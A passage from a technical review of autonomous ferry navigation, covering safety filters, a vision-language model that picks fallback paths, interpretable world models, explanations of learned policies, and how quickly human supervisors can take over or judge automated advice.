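Trende and Ögren prove that if neither a left nor a right turn keeps the boat on its side of the line, no other steering can. A badly chosen line can rule out safe routes, so the filter compares 12 orientations and uses the one that changes the intended command least. In simulation, the boat hit no obstacles slower than itself and was delayed by 6.8 seconds on average. The delay was 10.3 seconds when the line was always drawn at the nearest point of the obstacle, and more than 30 seconds with two older barrier functions. They also ran the filter on a real hydrofoil boat.

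When the filter has to enforce several lines at once, it prevents the boat from entering any passage too narrow for a U-turn. This makes sense for a boat that can't stop, but it would keep a ferry out of many berths.

### A filter with bands around other boats

Strawn and colleagues built a filter that uses conformal bands around the forecast tracks of other moving agents. It tries to stay close to the track the policy would have taken while meeting this condition at each step ahead:

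distance to the forecast position ≥ band + minimum clearance

If the band around a kayak's forecast position extends 6 m and the minimum clearance is 5 m, the ferry has to stay at least 11 m from that position. This keeps it at least 5 m from the kayak itself, as long as the kayak stays inside the band.

In a collision-avoidance simulator that did not model vessels, the filter reduced a learned controller's collisions by 80%. With a more cautious controller, it reduced the number of timed-out runs by 67%.

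The filter is a neural network. The team trained it with a penalty for violating the distance condition, which encourages tracks that respect the bands but doesn't guarantee them. The probability guarantee applies to tracks that satisfy the condition, and the network could still output one that doesn't. A ferry would need a further check on the filter's output, or a solver that enforces the condition directly.

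### Does the policy still matter?

Early in training in Vaaler's simulation, policies that had learned almost nothing crashed in many episodes without the filter, but never crashed with it on courses with fixed obstacles. This is the best evidence that the policy's quality might affect only comfort and punctuality if the filter corrects every dangerous command. However, the filter had an accurate vessel model and reliable obstacle data on those courses.

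On the water, errors in the vessel model would weaken this protection. A filter that assumes normal braking may not order full reverse until the quay is 31 m away. If the ferry can brake at only 0.08 m/s², it hits the quay at about 1.1 m/s. A better policy would probably have slowed the ferry earlier, so the filter's error would not have caused a collision.

The policy also determines how often the filter has to intervene. If the filter fails to prevent a collision after one dangerous command in 100, a vessel whose policy issues one such command a day would collide about every 100 days, compared with about every 100 years if the policy issued one a year. Because the filter changes commands as little as possible, it often intervenes at the last moment. Vaaler and colleagues observed that the vessel was already very close to obstacles when the corrections began.

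A policy can also learn to depend on the filter. The team trained policies with the filter on, then switched it off and tested them on 100 courses with fixed obstacles:

| Penalties during training | Runs without a collision, filter off |
|---|---|
| For collision risk and for being corrected | 99% |
| For collision risk only | 99% |
| For being corrected only | 94% |
| None | 23% |

Without either penalty, the policy had no reason to avoid obstacles, since the filter always did so. Developers should therefore also test the policy with the filter off, because the filter's success could hide a policy that would crash on most courses by itself.

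The calculation of one collision in a century also assumes that the filter fails independently of the policy. If both rely on a camera that misses a swimmer, the filter approves the dangerous command. Inaccurate positions can also cause a filter to fail, as happened with the collision check in the Singapore Strait benchmark.

The reported uncertainty in those positions is useful only if it is correct. If the ferry's tracker reports that another boat's position is accurate to 2 m when its errors are 6 m, a filter that adds a 2 m margin will let the ferry get too close. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares the tracker's reported uncertainty with its errors and, during training, gives less weight to examples where the two disagree. Its barrier filter also keeps the vessel further from ships whose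 positions are uncertain.

In simulation, this achieved an 82.0% success rate with ten other ships, more ships than the policy was trained with. That rate is far too low for a ferry. The simulated ships held straight courses at constant speed, so the test didn't include a sudden turn like the one at Agdenes.

A filter is still worth having because it stops many of the policy's errors. It protects best when the policy has accurate information but makes a bad decision. Giving the filter a separate sensor, such as radar when the policy relies on a camera, would make the two less likely to miss the same swimmer.

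### When stopping makes things worse

The filter needs a safe state to send the vessel to. Stopping and holding position, the obvious choice, requires working thrusters and a reliable position fix, and it doesn't protect the vessel from other traffic, as the Lake Erie collision showed.

The right fallback manoeuvre depends on the situation. For the ferry, reasonable first actions might be:

| Situation | Problem with stopping and holding position | Reasonable first action |
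|---|---|---|
| Open water, little traffic, good position fix | Little, for a short time | Stop and hold position |
| Mid-channel, large ship approaching | The ship may be unable to stop or turn away | Leave the channel by the shortest clear route |
| Beside a bridge pier, weakened thruster | A current of 0.4 m/s could carry the ferry 24 m in a minute | Move away from the pier while some thrust remains |
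| Position fix lost | The ferry can't tell whether it is drifting | Slow down and steer by compass and radar |
| Swimmer or diver alongside | The propellers keep turning | Stop the propellers if there is room to drift |
| Fire on a nearby boat | Passengers stay close to the fire | Move away, upwind if possible |

Engineers can prepare and test each manoeuvre in advance, but an autonomous ferry has to choose the right one. A filter that uses only distances and speeds can handle an approaching ship, but it cannot account for a small flag that means divers are below, or for smoke that makes one side of the channel more dangerous.

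### A language model that chooses the manoeuvre

*Foundation models on the bridge* uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text, to choose what the vessel does after an alert. A program first marks the water in one image from the forward camera and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water and at least 40 pixels from anything else. The model receives the image with the paths numbered and answers with what it sees, what that implies and the number of the path it chooses, or zero to hold position.

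The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot until an operator ashore takes over with a joystick. If the model takes too long or gives an invalid answer, or if the program finds no clear path, the vessel holds its position and notifies the operator. The model never creates a route itself, but the program that draws the paths could still make a mistake.

The team tested this on 40 harbour scenes, ten with a diver's flag, ten with a person in the water, ten with a fire and ten with a warning sign. The fires and signs were AI edits to real images. At least 11 people rated the possible paths in each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the raters accepted it.

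| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the raters' best choices | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| Faster model, majority of three answers | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

The best model did better than the fixed rules, but the raters accepted its choice in only 68% of the scenes. With only 40 scenes, the 95% interval for that figure is 52 to 80%. The models also described scenes better than they chose paths, so a sensible explanation doesn't mean that the path is right.

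The models did worst on scenes with people in or under the water. The quarter of all answers that showed the poorest understanding of the scene included 64% of the answers about diver's flags and 30% of those about a person in the water, but only 1% of those about fires. The models often mistook the flag or a distant person for a buoy or clutter.

The team simulated the boat's movement after the choice of path in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the chosen paths had taken the boat 3.5 m further from the fire on average, whereas keeping course had taken it 4.3 m closer. The gain was small partly because the boat moved at only 1 knot.

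The delay limits how a ferry could use the method. In the 16 seconds the best model took to answer, a ferry moving at 2.5 m/s would travel 40 m, which is more than its full stopping distance. The study avoids this problem by assuming the boat starts from rest. A moving ferry would have to start braking at once and use the answer to decide what to do next. After 16 seconds in full reverse, it would have travelled 27 m and still be moving at 0.9 m/s.

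The team also ran the complete sequence five times on a small research ferry in a sheltered harbour, each time with a diver's flag and with operators in a remote operations centre. In the run described in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path in mid-channel, away from the buoy that carried it, before the operator took over. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. The runs show that the choice, the movement and the handover work together on a real vessel, but not that the vessel would notice the danger by itself, because the team raised the alerts by hand.

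The model also makes only one choice per alert, so it can't respond if the diver surfaces somewhere else. It can't choose to back away either, because all the paths lead forward. In glare, spray or darkness, the program that finds the water and the model that chooses the path could fail together, since both rely on the same image.

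## Making the controller's predictions readable to a person

When the policy turns the ferry to starboard, it outputs only a thrust and a rudder angle. A supervisor can't tell from those two numbers whether the ferry is about to pass behind a motorboat or is heading for the wrong berth. An interpretable prediction is a forecast in quantities that a person can check, such as the ferry's track over the next minute. Engineers can build a world model that predicts such quantities directly, constrain part of its latent state to represent them, or leave the policy as it is and explain its commands afterwards.

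### What the screen could show

| What the supervisor sees | Where it comes from | When it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry's intended track, with a band for its uncertainty | The rollout that the planner chose, with a band based on past errors or on disagreement between several models | With a policy alone, which outputs only the present command |
| Expected tracks of other boats, with bands | The program that tracks and forecasts them | For boats and swimmers that no sensor has detected |
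| The collision rule in force | The mode of a statechart like Krasowski and Althoff's | With a policy that learned the rules only through its reward |
| The rejected alternative | Another candidate from the planner, with its score | With a policy, which doesn't compare routes |
| Any change by the safety filter | The difference between the policy's command and the filter's | On a vessel without a filter |

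In a crossing, the text beside the chart might be: "Give way. Turning to starboard to pass 15 m behind the motorboat. Rejected: slow down and wait, arriving 20 seconds later. Safety filter: no change."

A planner already produces most of this information, because it compares tracks before choosing one. Choosing which rejected alternative to show takes some care, because the second-best of 300 candidates is probably almost the same track, half a metre to one side. A useful program would group the candidates into passing ahead, passing behind and waiting, and show the best of each group.

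To draw a 25-second track for a policy, a program has to run the policy inside a world model for 25 one-second steps, as in training. An error in either the policy network or the world model can put the track in the wrong place.

### A digital twin that draws the filter's path

The digital twins used for testing can also receive live data from a real vessel. *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels* (2024), a review, grades digital twins from 0, for a stand-alone model, to 5, for one that also controls the vessel. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* describes a three-dimensional twin of the Trondheim Fjord, built in a game engine, that displays two of the items in the table. It draws the safety filter's predicted path in green, changing to red where the prediction becomes unsafe.

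For other vessels, the twin draws a green path that widens with time. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining forecasts with measurements, estimates each vessel's position and velocity from real AIS messages and simulated lidar, then projects the position forward at constant velocity. If the estimates for a motorboat have standard deviations of 2 m in position and 0.5 m/s in speed, its forecast position has a standard deviation of √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 m after ten seconds and about 15 m after 30 seconds.

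The band can be badly wrong if the boat turns. A motorboat at 5 m/s that starts turning at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second will be 24 m, or more than four standard deviations, from its forecast position after ten seconds. Engineers can add an allowance for turns, but this widens the band around every boat, including those that go straight. The twin's forecasts were fairly accurate on the open sea but sometimes became unstable near the coast, where a ferry would need them most. The team suspected that the constant-velocity assumption or the game engine caused the instability. The twin was not connected to a real vessel.

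The green path reliably shows what the filter is doing, because the filter takes its command from that plan. It is a less reliable guide to the policy, which proposes a command only for the present moment. If the path curves around a kayak, the filter has found a safe way past it, but the policy may still be proposing a straight course at every step.

### Predicting physical quantities directly

The simplest readable world model has a state s made up of positions, headings and speeds. The residual model that Buchholz and colleagues built for inspection craft has this kind of state because it adds a learned correction to the equations of motion. A program can draw the model's rollout on a chart without translating the state first, and an engineer can measure its errors in metres and degrees.

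The drawback is that someone has to list the quantities in advance, and other software has to extract them from the camera and radar. If the list includes boats but not mooring ropes, the forecast will never include a rope across the channel. A world model trained on images could in principle learn to represent ropes without anyone listing them, but the probes on FlowMo-WM showed that people may be unable to read such information from the latent numbers.

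Showing the supervisor the predicted images instead doesn't fully solve this. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) points out that two images can be almost identical pixel by pixel and still correspond to very different physical states. So a forecast image can look right while the ferry's predicted position is wrong.

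### Giving latent numbers a physical meaning

Mao and colleagues, who also developed the calibrated safety forecasts described earlier, train a world model on images but require some of its latent numbers to match physical quantities such as position and angle. They call a model physically interpretable if those numbers match such quantities and change over time according to physical equations.

Training such a model would be easy with the exact state for every image, but real sensors give only approximate values. The team therefore uses weak supervision. Each image comes with a set of samples ξ₁ to ξ₅₀ that scatter around a rough estimate of the state. The training penalises the distance between the model's readable numbers z* and the average of the samples:

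loss = ‖z* − average(ξ₁, …, ξ₅₀)‖²

In the experiments, the team created the samples from the true state. At a noise level of 5%, they shifted each true value at random by up to 2.5% of its possible range in either direction, then drew samples from an interval around the shifted value that spanned 5% of the range. For a ferry in a channel 200 m wide, the shift would be up to 5 m. Averaging 50 samples removes most of the scatter but leaves the shift. But over thousands of images, shifts to the left and right cancel out, so the network can learn positions more accurate than any one label.

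Errors in a real position receiver may not cancel. If reflections from a steel bridge always shift the ferry's measured position 3 m east, the network will learn that error too, and the supervisor will see a tidy track 3 m east of the real one.

To predict the future, the model uses equations of a known form:

z*ₜ₊₂ = φ(z*ₜ, z*ₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁; θ)

Training adjusts only the physical parameters θ, such as a mass or a length. The model takes two successive states because speed can't be determined from a single position. On the ferry, two positions one second apart would give a poor long forecast. If each had an independent error of 0.5 m, the speed would be off by about 0.7 m/s, and the position 25 seconds later by about 18 m. The ferry would need a longer history or a separate speed sensor.

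The team compared two designs, each in two versions. The one-stage design uses a single network to turn the image into readable numbers and the visual details needed to rebuild the picture. In the two-stage design, a model first learns to compress and rebuild images, and a second network then learns to extract the readable numbers from the compressed version. Each design has a continuous version and a codebook version, which replaces the latent numbers with the nearest entry from a list of 512.

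The team tested the models on a pole balanced on a cart, a lunar lander and a small racing car, with 60,000 recorded runs for each. The two-stage model with a codebook had the lowest and steadiest errors of the two-stage methods over 30-step rollouts of the car. The one-stage continuous model was about as good and sometimes better. For the pole and the lander, the learned values of θ were close to the true ones, which is good evidence that the readable numbers are correctly labelled. The team could not check this for the car because its true parameters were unknown.

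They also fed the rebuilt images to the original controller and measured how often it chose the right action:

| Design | Lander, exact labels | Lander, 10% noise | Cart and pole, exact labels | Cart and pole, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, continuous | 93.0% | 87.1% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| One stage, codebook | 85.5% | 78.3% | 95.0% | 87.2% |
| Two stages, continuous | 86.2% | 80.0% | 95.5% | 88.0% |
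| Two stages, codebook | 91.5% | 84.5% | 97.2% | 92.5% |

Mao and colleagues recommend the two-stage model with a codebook and describe the controller's actions as largely undisturbed. That description seems generous, because with 10% noise this model led the lander's controller to a wrong action about one time in six. The one-stage continuous model did better in every column and in the same test on the car.

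A correct label also depends on correct equations. The team expects the learned parameters to partly compensate for effects that the equations omit, such as delays in the motors. When that happens, engineers can't treat the fitted values as measurements, as in Sheltraw's river trials. If a ferry's model left out the current and most of its training runs went downstream, the model might learn too low a value for drag. An engineer who read that value would think the hull was cleaner than it was.

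### A latent state that describes the hull

The hull-adapting policy that Jiang and colleagues published in July 2026 uses a latent state that has a lot of structure but isn't readable. During training, one network converts nine physical coefficients for each simulated vessel (three peak accelerations, three drag rates and three Coriolis terms) into the nine latent numbers that the policy uses. On the water, a second network infers those latent numbers.

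The team applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the latent numbers that vary most from vessel to vessel. The first two components account for 63.7% and 27.3% of the variance, or 91% together, so an engineer could plot every vessel as a point on a two-dimensional chart with little loss of information.

However, the paper doesn't identify either component with a physical quantity, and each could mix thrust, mass and drag. A component's variance also doesn't measure its effect on steering, so the remaining 9% of the variance could still matter for some commands. A supervisor would find a message such as "braking is 20% weaker than usual" useful, unlike a point moving across an unlabelled chart.

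In a simpler experiment, the team changed only one factor, which scaled a vessel's inertia and drag together. One latent number rose or fell steadily with that factor. When the factor changed abruptly during a run, the latent number settled at its new value within about a second. Engineers might be able to label the ferry's latent numbers similarly, by adding known loads and recording how the numbers change.

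The policy could also use estimates of the nine physical coefficients instead of latent numbers. Jiang and colleagues argue that estimating exact parameters during operation is often unreliable and unnecessary for good control. Their argument is plausible for path tracking, but for a passenger ferry, a slightly less accurate policy might be acceptable if it lets an engineer check the estimates against a brake test.

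### Explaining a finished policy

A team at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) made an early attempt to explain a policy that was already trained. Its network docks a simulated vessel in a model of Trondheim harbour from up to 400 m away, with no other traffic. The network takes nine inputs, including the position relative to the berth, the speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It outputs five commands: the force and angle of each of the two rear thrusters, and the force of a bow thruster.

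In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) trained a simpler model, called a linear model tree, to imitate this policy. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the berth is more than 50 m away. The results lead to one of many leaves, each containing a linear formula for every command. The tree runs alongside the policy and has no influence on the vessel.

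The explanation comes from the formula in the leaf. The share of input i is its contribution divided by the total size of all the contributions:

Iᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + …)

where xᵢ is the input's value and wᵢ its weight. Suppose the leaf calculates thrust as 0.5 × distance to berth − 8 × speed + 1 × distance to obstacle. At 20 m from the berth, 2 m/s and 4 m from the obstacle, the contributions are +10, −16 and +4. Their sizes add up to 30, so the shares are +33%, −53% and +13%. The explanation is that the vessel's speed was the main reason for the thrust command and reduced it.

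Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, improved the tree's imitation of the docking agent by fixing the order in which the tree tests its inputs. It tests position and heading first, then obstacles, and finally speeds.

| Tree | Leaves | Average error, as a share of each command's range |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | 681 | 7.6–9.3% |
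| Second paper, questions in any order | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Second paper, fixed order | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |
| Second paper, fixed order | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |

Some errors were larger than these averages. For one rear thruster, the 312-leaf tree was off by 3.6 kN on average, with a standard deviation of 7.8 kN. In the first paper, the tree differed most from the policy in runs where the policy crashed, so explanations based on the tree would be least reliable for the runs an investigator would most need to understand. Gjærum and colleagues suggest using a large difference between the tree and the policy as an alarm, which may be a better use for the tree than explaining the policy.

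The tree should be fast, because even the deepest leaf of the 312-leaf tree requires only 12 questions and a few multiplications. Both papers describe the method as suitable for real time, but neither measures the time per explanation. The reported times are for building trees, and one with 50 leaves took 118 seconds with the fixed order and 171 seconds without it.

The leaf's formula also leaves out the tests that led to the leaf. Suppose the tree tests whether an obstacle is within 10 m and, if so, the formula is full reverse with a small adjustment for speed. The obstacle caused the command, but the explanation gives it a share of zero and attributes everything to speed. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also that a leaf with a constant command gives no explanation.

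They designed one display for developers, which plots every input's share over time, and a simpler one for seafarers, which combines the shares into four bars for distance to berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. Each bar adds up the sizes of the shares without their signs, so a long velocity bar shows that speed mattered but not whether it increased or reduced the thrust. The team hadn't tested either display on users.

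Members of the group later published another paper on model trees, as well as *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022). The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites both. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the controller to act differently. For the ferry, it might be "I would have kept my speed if the kayak had been 15 m further away." Unlike "obstacle 13%", this refers to something the supervisor can see on the water.

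### When a correct picture gives the wrong reason

An explanation is faithful to the extent that what it shows determined the controller's action. Suppose the ferry's world model compresses camera images into 200 latent numbers. A decoder, a network that turns those numbers back into a picture, draws a kayak ahead and the ferry's track curving around it to starboard with 12 m to spare. The policy takes the same 200 numbers as input, but it never learned to use the ones that describe the kayak, and it turns to starboard because the berth is on that side.

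The picture shows the kayak's position and the track correctly but suggests a false reason for the turn. If the kayaker then paddles to starboard, the supervisor will expect the ferry to turn further or slow down, but it will do neither.

Engineers can test for this by changing the displayed quantity inside the model. They record the latent state h and the policy's command π(h). They then adjust h as little as possible until the decoder draws the kayak 10 m further to starboard, directly in the ferry's path, with everything else unchanged. Finally, they give the new state h′ to the policy and measure

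effect = ‖π(h′) − π(h)‖

If the rudder stays at 10 degrees to starboard, the policy isn't using the displayed kayak. The test must use a position that calls for a different command, because moving a kayak that is already 200 m away shouldn't change the command. Engineers should also make random changes of the same size to h. If those affect the rudder just as much, the policy may be reacting to an unfamiliar state.

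A second test helps to interpret the first. The latent state may describe the kayak twice, with the decoder reading one description and the policy the other. Engineers can check this by removing the kayak from the camera image and running the whole controller again:

| Moving the displayed kayak changes the command | Removing it from the image changes the command | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The policy uses the displayed information |
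| No | Yes | The policy responds to the kayak through other numbers |
| No | No | The policy ignores the kayak in this situation |
| Yes | No | The edit probably disturbed something else |

Jiang and colleagues ran a coarse version of the first test by replacing the latent numbers that describe the hull with their averages over the training data. In simulation, the average position error rose from 0.84 to 2.18 cm, worse than the 1.49 cm of a policy trained without these numbers. The policy clearly uses the numbers, but because the test replaced all nine at once, it can't show which physical property any of them represents.

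### A readable world model beside an opaque policy

The case for this arrangement is that a supervisor mostly needs to know where the ferry will go, and a forecast can be right about that even if the policy's reasons remain hidden. In the kayak example, an accurate forecast would show the ferry's and kayak's tracks meeting. The run-time monitor can also compare the forecast with the ferry's actual motion every second, whereas nobody can check an explanation of the policy's reasons so directly. Anyone who knows that the ferry needs 31 m to stop can also see that a prediction of a stop within 15 m is wrong.

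The first objection is that the rollout can predict the policy's future commands only by running the policy on predicted inputs. If the policy works from images, the world model must produce images good enough to make the policy act as it would on the water. In the lander test, images from the two-stage model with a codebook led to the right action 91.5% of the time, even with exact labels. If the errors were independent, the chance of 25 right actions in a row would be 0.915²⁵, or about 11%. Many wrong actions would hardly change the track. However, the test images were reconstructions of recorded scenes, and predicted images would probably be worse.

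A readable display can also look more complete than it is. If the camera misses a swimmer, the supervisor sees a smooth track through empty water, which suggests that the way is clear. A list of latent numbers would not give that false impression.

A planner that scores tracks in the readable model avoids part of this problem, because the command comes from the track shown on the screen. Moving the predicted kayak would change the track's score and possibly which track the planner chooses. The planner could also display the score's parts, such as time saved and distance from the kayak. If engineers prefer an opaque policy because it is faster or steers better, the screen can still show the policy's forecast track, but it should leave out any reason that hasn't passed the editing test.

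## Whether readable predictions help a human supervisor

A forecast on a screen prevents an accident only if the supervisor looks at it, understands it, judges that it is wrong or dangerous, decides to take over, and gets a command to the thrusters in time over a working link. If each of these five steps has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A better display that raised the chance of understanding to 99% would raise the total only to 65%. In the Lake Erie collision, the remote pilot's navigation cameras were off, so a clearer forecast would probably not have helped.

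### Thirteen seconds to start braking

A kayak is 120 m ahead of the ferry and approaching at 1.5 m/s, and the controller hasn't reacted. If braking begins after t seconds, the ferry will have travelled 2.5t metres by then and will need another 31.25 m to stop. The kayak travels 1.5t metres before the braking and 1.5 × 25 = 37.5 m during it. For the ferry to be at rest when they meet,

2.5t + 31.25 + 1.5t + 37.5 = 120

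which gives t ≈ 12.8 seconds. Stopping with 10 m to spare would leave only 10.3 seconds.

If video takes half a second to reach a supervisor ashore and a command takes half a second to reach the vessel, the supervisor has 11.8 seconds left to notice the kayak, understand the situation, decide what to do and take the controls.

*Foundation models on the bridge* cites first results from highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that a takeover can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. With a 20-second takeover and one second of link delay, the ferry starts braking when the kayak is 36 m away. They collide about ten seconds later at a closing speed of 3 m/s, only slightly less than the 4 m/s without any intervention. To prevent the collision with a takeover this slow, the supervisor would have to start reacting when the kayak is about 153 m away.

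On large ships the delay can be much longer. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) uses expert knowledge to estimate how long an operator needs to take over an ocean-going merchant vessel safely. The estimates vary a lot but run to minutes, partly because the operator may have to walk to the controls. Merchant ships in open water often have minutes to spare, but the ferry in its harbour doesn't.

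The length of the forecast also matters. Without braking, the ferry and the kayak would meet after 30 seconds. A 25-second forecast wouldn't show the collision until five seconds had passed, which would cut the supervisor's available time from 11.8 seconds to 6.8. A display for this ferry should therefore show the forecast for at least the next 30 seconds, and preferably the next minute.

Engineers can also give the supervisor more time by lowering the ferry's speed. At 1.5 m/s it would stop in 15 seconds, and braking could begin as late as 28.8 seconds after the kayak was 120 m away. A 20-second takeover would then succeed with almost eight seconds left. This is another reason to have the ferry slow down automatically after an alarm and let the supervisor decide what happens next.

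### Several vessels per operator

Most remote operations centres still assign one operator to each vessel, according to *Foundation models on the bridge*, but companies hope that one person will eventually supervise many. Imagine an operator who looks at each ferry for five seconds in turn. If the kayak appears just after the operator has moved on to the next screen, the longest possible wait comes straight out of the 11.8 seconds:

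| Ferries per operator | Longest wait | Time left to understand, decide and act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 11.8 s |
| 2 | 5 s | 6.8 s |
| 3 | 10 s | 1.8 s |
| 4 | 15 s | None, 3.2 s too late |

An alarm would shorten the wait, provided the controller or monitor had detected the danger. But two ferries may need help at once. If an operator supervises three ferries and each needs full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others, then when one needs help there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the other two does as well. Fog or a failed radio mast would affect all three together.

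*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these factors on 32 people, some navigators and some gamers, in simulated emergencies at NTNU. Participants supervised one vessel or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with the emergency, and worked with or without a decision support system. Each participant handled one event that the automation detected and handed over, then one that they had to detect themselves.

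Participants performed worse with three vessels, with the 20-second limit and without decision support. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. With so few people, the comparisons can detect large effects but can't reliably detect small ones. Even the 20-second limit was longer than the 11.8 seconds the ferry supervisor had in the kayak encounter, so the test was easier in that respect.

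WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a Norwegian centre has supervised three real ships at the same time, the Yara Birkeland and two ASKO vessels. This shows that the arrangement can run, but not how well one person would handle an emergency on any of the three. According to *Foundation models on the bridge*, there was no known published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

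### What navigators learn from a transparent display

Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, has three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. A predicted track for the next minute should mainly help with the third.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment with navigators. Thirty-four navigators were asked to interpret an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four versions of the display, which showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

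More transparent displays improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic made everything harder whatever the display, except that navigators with more transparent displays still understood the system's reasoning well.

However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed the reasons for them. The researchers advise care in time-critical uses. If reading the reasons took four extra seconds, that would be about a third of the ferry supervisor's 11.8 seconds but about 3% of a two-minute review of a plan. The experiment measured understanding, but a navigator who fully understands a situation may still act too late.

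*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, describes how the team observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they use, then worked with five to design these displays. Displays designed with less care might well increase workload.

Studies in other safety-critical fields show a similar but weaker result. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 studies. The nine that measured situation awareness found either an improvement or no effect.

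*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear control-room simulators. In the first two, displays that explained individual components, such as controllers and protection systems, appeared to help. The paper limits that conclusion to component-level automation and contrasts it with the third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures. A learned controller that steers a ferry is closer to the automation in the third experiment.

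*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results for ships. The team tested displays with labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the displays that helped them foresee what would happen next, which is encouraging for forecast tracks. But the displays didn't improve awareness at every level, and the team noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making, so people may like a forecast partly because they don't have to make their own.

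### Following wrong advice

A supervisor is most needed when the controller is wrong, so the most direct test of oversight would be to show navigators a convincing but false forecast track and record how many notice. No such test on vessels seems to have been published. The closest maritime experiment gave people wrong recommendations rather than false forecasts.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had psychology students steer a ship on a screen to avoid one other ship. In each of 40 scenarios, a decision aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to respond. The aid's advice on turns was sometimes wrong.

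The first experiment had 72 students, and four of the 32 turn recommendations were wrong. The team told the students beforehand that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules. The students followed 68% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in an earlier study in which the aid ignored the rules. They also followed correct advice to turn left more often, 61% of the time compared with 48%. Explaining in advance what a controller takes into account may therefore help people decide when to believe it, and takes no time during an emergency. However, the comparison is between two separate studies, and the aid had also changed.

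The second experiment, with 56 students, tested information shown during the task. Half of them saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. This group followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for the group without the display. The difference isn't statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points lower with the display to 26 points higher, so the display could have helped a little or done substantial harm. The display also had no clear effect on how often students followed correct advice, how far they stayed from the other ship or how much they trusted the aid.

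Part of the problem may have been the numbers on the display:

| Difficulty | Turn recommendations | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 12 | 65–69% | 59% |

The displayed confidence fell by at most 15 points between the easiest and hardest cases, while the aid's accuracy fell by 41. A student who saw a confidence of 67% had little reason to suspect that the advice was wrong two times in five. Better calibrated figures might have helped more.

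The experiment is also hard to apply to real collisions because following the aid's wrong advice evidently wasn't the more dangerous choice. Students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The advice counted as wrong under a score that combined safety, efficiency and the rules. Students might be quicker to reject advice that sends them straight at another ship.

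Supervisors can also do harm by overriding good decisions. With the confidence display, the students rejected 39% of the wrong recommendations but also 24% of the right ones. If a ferry's controller were wrong in 1 encounter in 100 and its supervisor rejected decisions at the same rates, 10,000 encounters would include about 39 useful interventions and 2,400 unnecessary ones. Experienced supervisors of such a reliable controller would surely intervene less often, and most unnecessary interventions would only cause delay. But they could also become less likely to step in during the 100 encounters that needed it.

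More readable systems may encourage people to rely on them. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens in which transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. That extra dependence is good only when the automation is right.

A forecast track might help the supervisor more than a confidence figure because the supervisor can compare it with the water. If the screen shows the ferry's track running through a kayak that is visible on the camera, the supervisor can see the problem without knowing anything about probability. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that pictures of a manoeuvre's predicted outcome could help people more than confidence ratings did. To compare the track with the water, the supervisor needs the raw video as well as the chart, because the chart leaves out anything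 the controller failed to detect.

### Attention and the decision to intervene

A supervisor of a reliable ferry has little to do for long periods. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, participants watched for either 5 or 30 minutes before the emergency. The waiting time affected how bored they were but had only minor effects on how well they performed.

That is mildly reassuring, but half an hour is much shorter than a working shift, and the participants probably expected something to happen because they were in an experiment. If a ferry ran two shifts a day and needed an intervention every 50 days, its supervisors would work about 100 shifts for each intervention. A half-hour test can't show how such long waits affect a person's attention.

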